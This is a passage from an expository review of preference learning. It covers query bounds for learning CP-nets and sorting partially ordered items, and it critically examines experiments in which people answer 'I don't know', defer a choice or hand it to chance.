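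### Why counterexamples alone are not enough

Koriche and Zanuttini prove that a learner can't efficiently identify acyclic CP-nets (those whose arrows never form a circle) from equivalence queries alone, because a truthful counterexample may contain almost no information.

Suppose each guitar has a colour and 15 optional features. The buyer prefers red unless a guitar has four particular features, in which case she prefers gold. There are 1,365 possible sets of four. If the learner guesses that she always prefers red, the buyer can reply that she prefers gold on a guitar with all 15 features. This is true for every possible set, so it rules out none of them. If the learner guesses a particular set, the buyer can reply that she prefers red on a guitar with those four features and no others, which rules out only that set. A guess that made colour depend on all 15 features could lead to a more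 informative reply, but its table would have 32,768 rows.

The number of possible sets grows quickly, reaching about 3 × 10²³ when ten of 1,024 features are decisive. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the buyer's replies are truthful but as unhelpful as possible, so a learner would need fewer questions with a cooperative buyer. But a learner that can choose its own pairs doesn't have to rely on her cooperation. In the example with 15 features, the search described below could find all four decisive ones with at most 16 membership queries.

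Counterexamples are more useful when the learner can propose any ranking. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026) studies a learner that proposes a complete ranking of n items, such as restaurants, to a user who points out one pair in the wrong order. The learner can always find a ranking that is geometrically in the middle of those still possible. Any truthful correction then rules out at least 1/e of them, or about 37%, which for ten items implies at most 33 proposals. In Koriche and Zanuttini's problem, the learner may have no guess in the middle that is small enough to write down.

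### Finding a parent in four questions

With membership queries, the learner can find a parent by binary search. The learner needs two guitar specifications, A and B, such that the buyer prefers gold on A and red on B. At least one attribute that differs between them must be a parent of colour. Suppose there are 16 attributes, A and B differ in all 15 other than colour, and colour's only parent is brand, number 11 on the list. The learner starts from A, changes some attributes to their values in B, and asks whether the buyer prefers this guitar in gold or in red.

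1. It changes attributes 1 to 8, and she still prefers gold. The parent must be among 9 to 15.
2. It changes 1 to 12, and she prefers red. The parent must be among 9 to 12.
3. It changes 1 to 10, and she prefers gold. The parent must be 11 or 12.
4. It changes 1 to 11, and she prefers red. The parent is 11.

Each question roughly halves the list of candidates, so a search among n attributes takes at most log₂ n questions, rounded up, which is four for 16 attributes and ten for 1,024. Every question is a swap, because the two guitars differ only in colour. If colour has several parents, the search finds one of them, and the learner can search again when it finds another conflict.

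This is pure adaptive selection, with no protection against mistakes. If the buyer wrongly says "red" to the first question, the learner looks for the parent among attributes 1 to 8. The buyer then truthfully answers "gold" three times, and the search ends at attribute 8, which has no effect on her colour preference.

Koriche and Zanuttini's full method uses counterexamples to decide where to search. For a network with n attributes, r rows and e arrows, it needs at most r + e + 1 equivalence queries and e × log₂ n membership queries, with the logarithm rounded up. The guitar buyer's network has six rows and two arrows. If there were 13 more attributes she had no preferences about, making 16 in total, the method would need at most nine equivalence queries and eight membership queries. With 1,024 attributes, it would still need at most nine equivalence queries, and at most 20 membership queries.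 Irrelevant attributes add few queries because the method doesn't have to ask about them one by one.

### Doing without the whole-network question

Alanazi and colleagues use only membership queries. Their simplest method is for complete networks in which each attribute has at most one parent. For each attribute, the learner asks about two swaps, and every other attribute takes opposite values in the two backgrounds. If the buyer prefers gold against both backgrounds, colour has no parent, because a parent's value would have differed between the two. If her preference changes, the learner runs the binary search to find the parent.

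This takes at most 2n + e × log₂ n questions, where n is the number of attributes and e is the number of arrows. With 16 attributes and the maximum of 15 arrows, that is 92 questions, although there are 524,288 swaps. The researchers also prove that no method restricted to membership queries about swaps can guarantee success with fewer than 2n questions, which is 32 in this example.

The simple test fails if an attribute can have two parents, because their effects may cancel out. Susan likes a red shirt when her jacket and trousers are the same colour and a white one when they aren't. Changing both the jacket and the trousers from black to white leaves them matching, so she would still choose red. To handle up to k parents, Alanazi and colleagues use a larger set of backgrounds in which every group of k attributes takes every combination of values. For three other attributes and two parents,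 four backgrounds are enough. At least 2^k are always required, so a learner that allows for five parents needs at least 32.

If there is no limit on the number of parents, the learner may have to ask about every swap, which means 5,120 questions with ten attributes. It is hardest to be certain about a person with the simplest preferences. If she always prefers gold, any swap the learner has skipped could be the single exception. An equivalence query is powerful in theory and hard to replace in practice because it would settle this in one step.

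If some rows may be empty, the upper bound for the simple method doubles, from 92 questions to 184 in the example, because the learner has to ask each question in both directions. Two answers of "no" mean that the buyer has no preference. The doubling comes from the yes-or-no format, since a buyer who could say "neither" would give the same information in one answer.

A separate counting argument gives the minimum number of questions any learner needs in the worst case. With ten attributes and at most five parents each, as in Guerin and colleagues' main experiments, the largest network has 191 rows. Each row can hold either of two preferences, so there are at least 2¹⁹¹ possible networks. In the worst case, a question with three possible answers leaves at least a third of the possibilities, so the learner needs at least 121 questions, even if it can ask about any pair. The guitar program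 may have asked only about 20 comparisons, plus ten general questions. Most of its simulated buyers had smaller networks, but with so few answers the program had to rely heavily on its default preferences.

Koriche and Zanuttini used a subtler argument to claim that their own method needs close to the minimum number of questions. Alanazi and colleagues found that, when attributes can have many parents, Koriche and Zanuttini had mistakenly assumed more rows than an acyclic network can hold. On the corrected figures, the method needs at most about 2.4 times the minimum in the worst case, plus log₂ n + 1 questions for each arrow. This is still a good result, but weaker than the original claim.

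### Respondents who withhold answers or give wrong ones

Alanazi and colleagues then drop the assumption that every answer is correct. They suppose that an adversary has chosen in advance a set of swaps on which the respondent fails. A "limited" respondent answers "I don't know" to those swaps, and a "malicious" one gives the wrong answer. Both answer truthfully about every other swap. "Malicious" here includes people who misunderstand a question as well as people who answer wrongly on purpose.

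In both cases the respondent is persistent, meaning that she always gives the same answer to the same question. The learner therefore never repeats a question, because repeating it would add no information and might annoy her. When people sometimes reverse their answers, asking again can be informative.

These results cover only complete networks, so every swap has a right answer and the two options are never incomparable. A person who answers "I don't know" therefore has a preference they haven't given. The researchers suggest that the person may not know the items well enough to answer, or may ignore the question.

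A row in a table with k parents applies to 2^(n−1−k) swaps. If the respondent answers none of them, no other question can reveal what the row contains. In the original three-attribute example, each row of the colour table applies to only one swap, so a single missing answer is enough to prevent the learner from identifying the network.

When the failures are more spread out, the learner can use neighbouring questions. Suppose the buyer won't say whether she prefers gold or red on a particular guitar with 16 attributes. The learner can ask about gold and red again in 15 neighbouring questions, each of which changes one other attribute of both guitars. If colour has at most one parent, at least 14 of the 15 have the same right answer as the original question, so the learner takes the majority answer. Alanazi and colleagues prove that this works if no set of neighbours contains more than n −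 2 − 2k withheld answers, or more than ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ − k − 1 wrong ones, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 16 attributes, the limits are as follows.

| Most parents per attribute | Withheld answers allowed among 15 neighbours | Wrong answers allowed among 15 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

Withheld answers are easier to handle than wrong ones because the learner can detect them and needs extra questions only after a refusal. It can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones, so it has to replace every question with a vote over several answers. This raises the 92 questions in the earlier example to as many as 1,380.

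If the refusal was honest and the row is really empty, the buyer will also refuse the neighbours in that row, which with one parent are at least 14 of the 15. The only possible vote then comes from a different row, and the learner will copy a preference that she doesn't have. It could avoid this by looking at the pattern of refusals. Refusals that fill a whole row suggest that she has no preference there, while scattered refusals suggest that she didn't know or didn't bother. Alanazi and colleagues don't use the pattern in this way, but the test would take little extra work.

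Wrong answers may also cluster. A buyer who has confused two brand names will give the wrong answer to every question about brand, so a vote among the neighbours will confirm her mistake.

Alon and colleagues show that each false counterexample in the restaurant problem can also add a number of rounds proportional to the number of items, because the learner must always propose a consistent ranking. If the learner could predict each pair separately, by a majority vote among the rankings still in contention, it could limit the increase to a fixed number of rounds per false counterexample. But those majorities may form a cycle, even though each ranking is consistent.

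### Sorting items that may be incomparable

The proofs about swaps use the structure of the attributes. Without attributes, a learner can infer missing comparisons only by transitivity, and how many it can infer depends on how often the person finds items incomparable.

Suppose first that she can rank ten items from best to worst without ties. There are 3,628,800 possible rankings. Each question has two possible answers, so 21 questions can distinguish at most 2,097,152 rankings, and she needs at least 22 in the worst case. This standard argument appears in *Simpler Optimal Sorting from a Directed Acyclic Graph* (2024). Ten items form 45 pairs, so transitivity can supply at most 23 of the comparisons in the worst case.

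Now suppose she finds all ten items incomparable. The learner has to ask about all 45 pairs, because even after 44 refusals she might prefer one item in the last pair to the other, and no earlier answer would contradict that. The learner can't combine refusals as it combines decisive answers, because incomparability is not transitive, as the tenant's three flats showed.

A learner can sometimes infer incomparability if it also has decisive answers. Suppose three flats differ only in rent, at £850, £900 and £950, and the tenant prefers lower rent. If she finds a fourth flat incomparable to both the cheapest and the most expensive, she must find it incomparable to the middle one too. If she preferred the middle flat to the fourth, she would also have to prefer the cheapest to the fourth. If she preferred the fourth flat to the middle one, she would also have to prefer it to the most expensive.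 Either preference would contradict her answers.

*Sorting and Selection in Posets* (Daskalakis, Karp and colleagues, 2007) measures how much of this a learner can achieve at best. A poset is a partially ordered set, and its width is the size of the largest group of items in which every pair is incomparable. A full ranking has width 1, the tenant's original three flats have width 2, and ten mutually incomparable items have width 10. When asked about two items, the person can say which is better or that they are incomparable. The paper treats "incomparable" as a permanent fact about the items, not as a sign that someone has yet to work out the true order.

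With no limit on width, a learner must ask about every pair in the worst case, which takes exactly n(n − 1)/2 questions. If the width is at most w, the number of questions needed is proportional to n log n + wn. The first term is the usual number of comparisons for sorting, and the second is added because some items may be incomparable.

The method that achieves this adds items one at a time. It divides the items it has already sorted into at most w chains, each fully ranked. For each chain, it uses binary search to find the worst item that beats the new one and the best item that the new one beats. Everything between them is incomparable to the new item, by the same reasoning as with the three rents. Ordinary binary search would waste questions, so the method weights each search towards the answers consistent with the most possible orders. Computing the weights may take a very long time,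 and the researchers also give a faster method that asks more questions.

For 1,000 items of width 5, the formula guarantees an answer within about 60,000 questions, out of 499,500 possible pairs. A full ranking of 1,000 items requires at least 8,530 questions. For ten items, the formula gives more than 45, the number of possible pairs, so it is useful only for long lists.

Random selection does badly here. If the items form w equal chains and items in different chains are always incomparable, a random question gets a refusal with probability about 1 − 1/w, or about nine times in ten when there are ten chains. Asking the most informative question each time may not be enough either, because every available question might have one answer that is far more likely than the others.

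A learner doesn't usually know a person's width in advance. Daskalakis and colleagues suggest starting with a guess of 2 and doubling it whenever the items don't fit. This multiplies the guaranteed number of questions by only about the logarithm of the width.

Someone choosing a flat may not need a complete order, only a list of the flats that no other flat beats. The learner can keep a shortlist of at most w flats and compare each new flat with those on it, which takes at most wn questions. If it goes through the flats and the shortlist in random order, it needs about (w + 1)n/2 questions on average. Fan, Zou and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Randomized Query Complexity of Finding Minimal Elements in Bounded-Width Posets* that no method that is always correct can do much better on long lists. For 1,000 flats of width 5, that is about 3,000 questions, compared with 999 if she can rank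 every pair. If ten flats are mutually incomparable, a shortlist saves no questions, because all ten belong on it and the learner must check all 45 pairs to be sure.

### What the proofs take for granted

All these results assume that the person's preferences stay fixed while she answers, even as she sees more options. They also assume that she doesn't get tired or quit partway through and, except in the results on faulty answers, that every answer is true. The learner must also identify her preferences exactly, which is demanding. Alanazi and colleagues suggest that an approximate network may be better when preferences depend on many attributes.

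Indifference gets little attention. Koriche and Zanuttini distinguish it from incomparability but leave it as an open problem, partly because a CP-net with ties may be impossible to satisfy. Daskalakis and colleagues extend their sorting results to any transitive relation with little extra work. This could accommodate ties, but only if the person can answer "equally good" and "incomparable" separately.

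The proofs also treat every question as equally hard to answer, which the researchers know is unrealistic. Koriche and Zanuttini use swaps partly because market researchers have found that people can meaningfully compare outcomes only if they differ in very few attributes. Alanazi and colleagues give the example of two laptops, which are easier to compare if they differ only in colour than if each has an attractive feature that the other lacks. But a drawback of swaps is that the binary search may describe a guitar that no one has ever made, with half the features of one model and half the features of another.

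Sorting requires asking the hardest questions. When two items are neighbours in a full ranking, no third item comes between them, so transitivity can't determine their order and the learner has to ask about them directly. Any method that sorts ten items must therefore ask about all nine neighbouring pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make the most mistakes on these pairs. If each item is one unit of utility better than the next, a person has a 73% chance of answering each of the nine questions correctly, but only a 6% chance of getting all nine right.

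## Paid choices between gambles with an "I don't know" answer

The proofs in the previous section mostly assume that people answer truthfully. Economists usually give people a reason to do so by paying them according to their choices. If a subject says she prefers one gamble to another, the experimenter may let her play it, so it is in her interest to name the one she wants. This works well when she chooses a gamble, but it is hard to know what to pay her if she says she doesn't know.

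### Why it is hard to pay for a refusal

If answering "I don't know" earned nothing, subjects would guess instead. If the experimenter flipped a coin to choose the gamble for them, some subjects would give that answer because they liked the coin flip. A coin flip can protect them against unknown odds, as in Gilboa and colleagues' example of the two bets. In some experiments from the 1980s, the experimenter chose for anyone who said "I do not know", so the payoff from that answer depended partly on the experimenter's judgement.

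A later design by Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer asked subjects to choose between a gamble and various sums of money. Subjects could say they were unsure over a range of sums, and 87% did so at least once, but they also had to name one sum at which they would switch. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) points out that only the switching point affected the payment. Subjects therefore had no financial reason to report the range accurately.

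Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, try to avoid these problems by not paying subjects for the pairs they compare. They estimate each subject's preferences from her answers, leaving out any "I don't know", and pay her according to what the estimate implies about a choice she never faced. A subject who knows her preference should report it, because that improves the estimate. If she doesn't know, she should say so, because a guess could make the estimate worse.

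Other economists had already used this kind of payment with adaptive selection. Adaptive selection can tempt a subject to lie early on so that she is offered better gambles later, but she has less reason to lie if she will never play the gambles she is asked about. Nielsen and Rigotti instead chose all their pairs in advance and showed them in random order.

### Bets on the word of the day

Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 639 Americans online for their main experiment. Each gamble paid one amount if Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another amount if it was not. The two reference gambles were a balanced one, which paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and a lopsided one, which paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise.

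Each subject compared each of the two reference gambles with the same list of 25 gambles, for a total of 50 questions. The list included both reference gambles, so two questions compared a gamble with itself and two compared the balanced gamble with the lopsided one. The researchers chose many of the other gambles to be close calls for someone who thought the chance of a verb was about one in three.

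Subjects could answer that they ranked the first gamble higher, ranked the second higher, ranked the two exactly the same, or didn't know how they ranked them. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret the third answer as indifference and the fourth as incomparability. Each subject also answered the same 50 questions as forced choices, and was paid based on one of the gambles she chose in that format. The order of the two formats was random.

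### Did the payments reward honesty?

The researchers tried two ways of turning answers into payments. For 138 subjects, they estimated a single number for how much the subject disliked risk, and used it to predict her choice between two gambles she had not been asked to compare. This method always selects one of the gambles, even if the subject would find them incomparable. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, argue that any procedure for turning incomplete preferences into a complete ranking involves a substantive choice about how to resolve incomparability.

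For the other 501 subjects, the program kept a "better" set and a "worse" set, each starting with ten random gambles. When a subject preferred a gamble to the reference gamble, the program replaced one member of the better set with an improved version of it, usually by adding $1 to both payments. When she preferred the reference gamble, the program changed the worse set instead. If she refused to choose, neither set changed. At the end, she got either a random gamble from the better set or the reference gamble, with equal probability.

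Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that the second method could reward dishonesty if a subject believed that the better set began with very good gambles. But even a subject with accurate beliefs could gain by refusing to choose. Suppose she cares only about the average payment and thinks a verb has a 50% chance. A gamble that pays $10 for a verb and $7 otherwise is worth $8.50 to her, and the lopsided gamble is worth $8. If she says she prefers the first, the program replaces a random gamble, worth $10 on average, with one worth $9.50, so she would do slightly better to say "I don't know."

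An answer that improved a gamble by $1 was worth at most half a cent on average. Only one subject in ten received a bonus, and a single answer changed at most one of the ten gambles in the better set, which mattered only half the time.

Subjects gave almost the same answers under both methods, and said "I don't know" in 2.6% of comparisons under one and 2.7% under the other. Nielsen and Rigotti consider this reassuring, because the two methods have quite different flaws. The similarity also suggests that subjects largely ignored the incentives and answered much as they would have without them. Most subjects probably answered honestly, though the payment scheme may have had little to do with it. When one gamble paid more whether or not the word was a verb, subjects named it as better 89% of the time.

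Explaining the estimation method in detail may have discouraged subjects from saying "I don't know". Of another 166 subjects who received a detailed explanation, 31% gave that answer at least once, compared with 41% of those who could choose whether to read about the method. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

### Many people refused, but rarely

In the main experiment, 39% of subjects said "I don't know" at least once, but that answer made up only about 3% of all responses. Those who used it did so 3.3 times on average, and the most undecided subject used it 17 times. Subjects gave decisive answers to about 93% of the questions that compared two different gambles, or 44 or 45 out of 48. A learner would therefore lose little by offering the extra answers. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choice probably approximates people's tastes fairly well in simple decisions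 like these.

The refusals also followed a pattern. Suppose a subject can't compare some gamble with the reference gamble. If another gamble pays more than the first in both cases, she shouldn't rank it below the reference gamble, because the first gamble would then rank below the reference gamble too. When subjects did rank such a gamble, they put it above the reference gamble 87% of the time. For gambles that paid less than the first in both cases, they preferred the reference gamble 78% of the time.

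The 78% is stronger evidence of a pattern than the 87%. Subjects preferred the alternative to the lopsided gamble in 83% of decisive answers, so 87% is only slightly higher than we would expect without a pattern. They preferred the reference gamble in only 17% of decisive answers when it was lopsided and 59% when it was balanced, both well below 78%.

### Did "I don't know" mean "equally good"?

Subjects said that two gambles were exactly the same in 4.5% of comparisons, which was more often than they said they didn't know. This surprised Nielsen and Rigotti, because exact equality should be a rare coincidence. But *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) also found that indifference was common when subjects could choose several items from a menu. In one group, 83% of the recovered preferences contained at least one tie.

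The simplest check used the questions that compared a gamble with itself. Subjects called the two gambles exactly the same 93% of the time and said "I don't know" less than 1% of the time, so they clearly understood what "exactly the same" was for. This doesn't establish that they used "I don't know" only for incomparability, but their explanations provide some evidence about how they used it. Of those who had said "I don't know", 75% said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and 17% said they didn't know how to compare them.

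Subjects also gave the two answers for different kinds of pairs. Each gamble can be plotted as a point, with one payment on each axis, to measure its distance from the reference gamble. The average distance from the lopsided reference gamble was 5.96 when subjects reported indifference and 9.20 when they said they didn't know. For the balanced one, the averages were 4.72 and 6.32. So subjects tended to report indifference between similar gambles, and to say they didn't know when a gamble paid much more than the reference in one case and much less in the other.

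Response times are weaker evidence. Subjects took 8.84 seconds on average to state a preference, 9.73 to report indifference and 10.49 to say they didn't know. But stating a preference was not significantly faster than saying "I don't know" (p = 0.076) or reporting indifference (p = 0.147). Under forced choice, subjects took about as long over the pairs they had been unable to rank (7.68 seconds) as over the pairs they had ranked (7.59 seconds).

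Nielsen and Rigotti could have used their data for a version of the small-improvement test. The improved gambles pay more in both cases, and questions about them should get more refusals after an answer of "I don't know" than after "exactly the same". The published check can't show this because it counts only decisive answers about the improved gambles. As a result, its figures for indifference (89% and 79%) and incomparability (87% and 78%) are nearly identical.

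### Gambles with hidden payments

Nielsen and Rigotti tested whether people would refuse more often when they had good reason to. They gave 200 new subjects gambles with some payments replaced by x or y, and told them only that each letter stood for an amount between $0 and $20. In each gamble below, the first amount is the payment if the word is not a verb, and the second is the payment if it is.

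| Comparison | Decisive answer | "Exactly the same" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 or $x, against $14 or $x | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| $14 or $x, against $8 or $x | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| $14 or $x, against $14 or $y | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| First pair with payments given as formulas | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Second pair with payments given as formulas | 39% | 11% | 51% |

In this experiment, 76% of subjects said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 39% in the main experiment. Hiding a payment made no difference when the payment didn't affect which gamble was better, as in the first two rows. So reluctance to use the button doesn't by itself explain the low refusal rate in the main experiment.

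But the extra refusals may not have been about incomparable outcomes. In the last pair, both gambles paid $5 if the word was not a verb. If it was a verb, one paid 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1) dollars and the other paid 8 − y + 3x − (2 × 3). Subtracting the second formula from the first leaves 2 + 2x − y. If every value of x and y from 0 to 20 is equally likely, this is positive about 80% of the time, so anyone who did the algebra had a good reason to choose the first gamble. Half the subjects said "I don't know", probably because they lacked the time or patience to work it out. A learner could have helped them by simplifying the formulas, but simplification would not help someone who finds two flats incomparable.

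### Uncertain odds or uncertain tastes

The main experiment doesn't show whether a subject refuses to choose because she doesn't know how likely a verb is or because she doesn't know how much risk she is willing to take. The difference matters to a learner because more information about the odds would help only in the first case.

The researchers asked subjects to estimate the probability of a verb and say whether they were certain of their estimate. Of the 47% who were uncertain, 43% had said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36% of those who were certain. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.075). Among the uncertain subjects, those who gave a wider range of estimates were no more likely to say "I don't know".

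Nielsen and Rigotti then ran the experiment with known odds on about 300 new subjects. Some saw three cards, one marked "verb", and others knew that the chance was one half. Of these subjects, 37% said "I don't know" at least once, almost the same share as before. So most of the "I don't know" answers in these experiments were probably about risk, and showing subjects a longer list of past words would not have helped much.

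### Forced choice and cycles

Subjects compared every gamble on the list with both reference gambles, and the reference gambles with each other, so the researchers could look for cycles of three. For example, a subject might prefer a listed gamble to the balanced reference gamble, the balanced one to the lopsided one, and the lopsided one to the listed one. Choices violated transitivity in 4.0% of cases under forced choice. In the format with four answers, the rate was 1.7% for decisive answers alone and 3.3% with reports of indifference included.

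The comparison with 3.3% is fairer, because a subject who can report ties has more ways to contradict herself. That difference is modest but statistically significant (p = 0.018). Forced choice seems to create some cycles, as in the example of the tenant's three flats.

Nielsen and Rigotti go further and say that indifference and incomparability can explain about a third of the violations under forced choice, but the true share is probably much smaller. They rely on the fact that 29% of these violations involved a pair that the subject had called equal or had been unable to rank, but 22% of the sets of choices without a violation also involved such a pair.

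### Do nearly all subjects have preferences they cannot complete?

When subjects gave a decisive answer in the format with four answers, they chose the other gamble under forced choice 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti call such a reversal an "indirectly revealed" incomparability, which the subject may not be aware of. By this measure, 95% of subjects have incomplete preferences, or 98% including those who said "I don't know".

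The 95% is much less informative than it sounds, because each subject had so many chances to reverse. Suppose that all subjects have complete preferences but sometimes make mistakes, so that each decisive answer has an independent 14% chance of reversing. With 44 decisive answers, the chance of at least one reversal is

1 − (1 − 0.14)^44 ≈ 99.9%

So random error alone would produce reversals in almost every subject. A reversal rate of 6.5% would be enough for 95% of subjects to reverse at least once. The fact that only 95% did suggests that some subjects were more careful or had clearer preferences than others, but it isn't evidence of incomparability.

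The error rate needed is not implausible either. A subject who names the wrong gamble 7.6% of the time in each format, independently, will contradict herself 14% of the time. About 6% of answers named a winner between two identical gambles, so subjects did make mistakes at roughly this rate.

Nielsen and Rigotti reply that reversals were not spread evenly over the questions. Subjects reversed more often on the pairs to which other subjects more often said "I don't know", with a correlation of 0.83 for pairs with the balanced gamble and 0.80 for pairs with the lopsided one. This rules out the simplest explanation, that people press the wrong button equally often on every question, and supports the view that some pairs are harder than others.

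But a pair can be hard because its gambles are nearly equal in value. The Bradley–Terry model, which assumes complete preferences, also predicts that reversals will cluster on such pairs. Under the model, two independent answers conflict 39% of the time when one gamble's utility is higher by one unit, and 9% of the time when it is higher by three. If people also say "I don't know" more often about close calls, those answers will correlate highly with reversals even if no two gambles are incomparable.

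The finding about distance is inconclusive, because gambles with very different payments can have nearly the same value. One gamble on the list paid $19 for a verb and $5 otherwise. For someone who thinks the chance of a verb is one in three, its average payment is $9.67, compared with $10 for the lopsided gamble.

Nielsen and Rigotti concede that they can't distinguish incomparability from random choice in the reversals. They also infer that even people willing to admit indecision are more indecisive than they realise, because 94% of the subjects who said "I don't know" reversed at least once. This adds little, since random error would make nearly all of those subjects reverse too. Asking the same pair several times in the same format would help, but only the pair of reference gambles came up twice in each format, and they don't report a reversal rate for it. The 39% of subjects who said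 they didn't know are better evidence of incomplete preferences than the 95% who reversed.

### Paying to postpone a choice

Other economists have looked for incomparability in people's choices, so they don't have to rely on what people say. Costa-Gomes and colleagues let students at St Andrews pay to put off a choice. The students chose among five headsets with similar prices but different strengths, such as a well-known brand or a wireless connection. They saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets, including the ten pairs.

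One group had to pick a headset from every menu. The other could say "I'm not choosing now", which cost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second if the menu later counted for payment. At the end, each student faced one of the menus again and had to choose. A student who was indifferent between her favourites had no reason to pay for the delay, since any of them would do.

About 35% of the students who could defer did so at least once, close to Nielsen and Rigotti's 39%. But the students who deferred did so on nearly half the menus, while Nielsen and Rigotti's refusers said "I don't know" to only about 7% of their questions. The menus and the cost of refusing also differed, so the headsets may not explain the whole gap. Still, refusals could be common with real goods even though they were rare with simple gambles.

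Students who could defer also contradicted themselves less. Among them, 71% never reversed a choice between two headsets from one menu to another, compared with 57% of those who always had to choose. But people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by simulating random choices from the menus on which each student had made a choice. After the correction, the figures were 61% and 57%.

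The students also filled in a questionnaire about how hard they found decisions in general. Among the most indecisive third, 78% were consistent when they could defer and 47% when they could not. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 72% and 70%. This fits the idea that undecided people pick arbitrarily when forced to choose, although these percentages don't include the correction for fewer choices.

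Deferral is still a doubtful sign of incomparability. In the first experiment, 58 students deferred on at least one menu with only one headset, about 40% of those in the deferral group who had passed the comprehension quiz. A single headset leaves nothing to compare, so these students must have misunderstood something or had another reason to wait. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis, and report that the main results hold with them included. The second experiment had no single-headset menus, so they could not identify similar students there.

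In the first experiment, students could try out the headsets before their final choice, so some may have paid for information. But students in the second experiment deferred about as often without that opportunity. The researchers acknowledge that deferral alone doesn't show that preferences are incomplete. However, a model of incomplete preferences, in which a person chooses only if one option beats all the others, fits more than 80% of the deferring students better than a model of complete preferences does, and fits 30% of them perfectly.

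Some of the indecision may have been temporary. Among students who always had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, although they received no new information. Having to choose may have helped them work out what they wanted. This is a reason for a learner to repeat some early questions later.

### Handing the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, infer incomparability when a subject repeatedly leaves the choice to a coin flip. Their subjects compared two urns of 100 balls, and a ball of the winning colour paid €15. The mix of red and black balls was unknown in one urn. In the other it was known, and went from all red to all black in steps of five balls over 21 questions. In each question, a subject could choose either urn or say "I am indifferent between the two urns". If she said she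 was indifferent, a fair random device chose for her.

This is a small-improvement test with 20 improvements. Suppose a red ball wins and the subject says that the unknown urn is exactly as good as one with 40 red balls. An urn with 45 red balls is better, so she can't also be indifferent between that and the unknown urn. A subject with complete preferences who cares only about her chance of winning should therefore use the random device at most once. But 48% used it more than once, usually in consecutive questions.

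Carelessness or an inability to notice small differences could also produce this pattern, so Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a guaranteed €7.50 for a different group. Only 10% of that group used the device more than once. The samples were small, with 35 and 40 subjects after the researchers removed those who made plainly bad choices, such as turning down a guaranteed €15. The difference is still too large for carelessness to explain.

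Some subjects may have liked the device because it reduced their exposure to the unknown urn. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) ran a further experiment to distinguish these people from those who could not rank the urns. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, the test was whether subjects would pay a small amount to use the device, as someone who values the protection should. About half of the repeat users behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, about a third as if they liked to randomise, and the rest fitted both descriptions. If these shares also apply to the first experiment, about a quarter of all subjects showed a clear sign of incomparability.

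Cettolin and Riedl count people as undecided if they won't pay for a coin flip, while Costa-Gomes and colleagues look for people who will pay to defer the choice. Deferring gives people time, which is useful to someone who can't decide. A coin flip settles the choice at once, and someone who can't rank the urns need not think it better than either urn. But she need not think the flip worse, even at a small price, so some of those who paid for it may also have been undecided.

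### Separating hedging from incomparability

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, criticise several of these designs. They object that deferral has too many other explanations, such as unstable preferences or a wish to keep one's options open. They also say that the scheme in a 2024 version of Nielsen and Rigotti's paper doesn't always reward honesty, and that a subject who likes coin flips has no way to indicate that preference to the algorithm.

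In their own experiment, 218 students in Toronto looked at two shapes and bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. A student could bet on the left shape or the right one, or let chance decide between the bets. For each bet, she also stated what known chance of winning the prize she would accept in its place, as either a single percentage or a range. The experimenters then drew a percentage at random. If it was above her range, she got that chance of winning, and if it was below, she kept the bet. If it fell within her range, a coin flip decided which of the two she got.

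Suppose she gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets. Halevy and colleagues prove that hedging can't explain these two ranges together, although a person with complete preferences might give a range because she likes to hedge.

1. Her ranges include 55%, so she has chosen a coin flip between the left bet and a 55% chance over simply having the 55% chance. If her preferences are complete, the coin flip must be at least as good to her. The same is true of the right bet.
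2. If she likes to hedge, an even mixture of the two coin flips must also be at least as good as the 55% chance.
3. In that mixture, half the time she gets one of the two bets, each with equal probability. That gives her a 50% chance of winning, whichever shape is larger. The other half of the time she gets the 55% chance, so overall she wins 52.5% of the time.
4. She would therefore have to like a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as much as a 55% chance, which makes no sense.

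The first step doesn't hold for a person with incomplete preferences. She may take the coin flip because she can't rank the bet against the 55% chance, not because she thinks the coin flip is at least as good.

Students let chance decide between the two bets in 63% of rounds. Halevy and colleagues attribute 32% of these cases to indifference, because the student had given exactly 50% for both bets. Another 38% fit complete preferences with a taste for hedging. The remaining 30% fit neither explanation, and the researchers interpret them as incomparability. They consider this share a minimum, because some students who could not rank the bets will have given answers that happen to fit complete preferences.

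For 73% of students, at least one of the 12 rounds didn't fit complete preferences. A few slips would be enough to produce this figure, and the same objection applies to Nielsen and Rigotti's 95%. Only 19% of students had five or more such rounds. But the answers were often far from the permitted region. When students gave a range, they violated the rule in the example by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 2.5 in the example.

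Two pairs of shapes had nearly the same areas, but one pair was squares and the other was rectangles. Students picked the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. Yet they gave exactly 50% for both bets half the time with the squares and only 18% of the time with the rectangles. They gave at least one range 32% of the time with the squares and 54% with the rectangles. People can compare squares by looking at one side of each, but to compare rectangles they have to trade off height against width. This supports the case for asking about swaps, which spare people such trade-offs.

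All the students wanted to pick the larger shape to win money, so their tastes could not conflict. They were unsure only about facts, and measuring the shapes would have settled the question. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects mostly seemed unsure about risk, which no measurement could resolve. The results are compatible, but a learner should respond differently to each kind of indecision.

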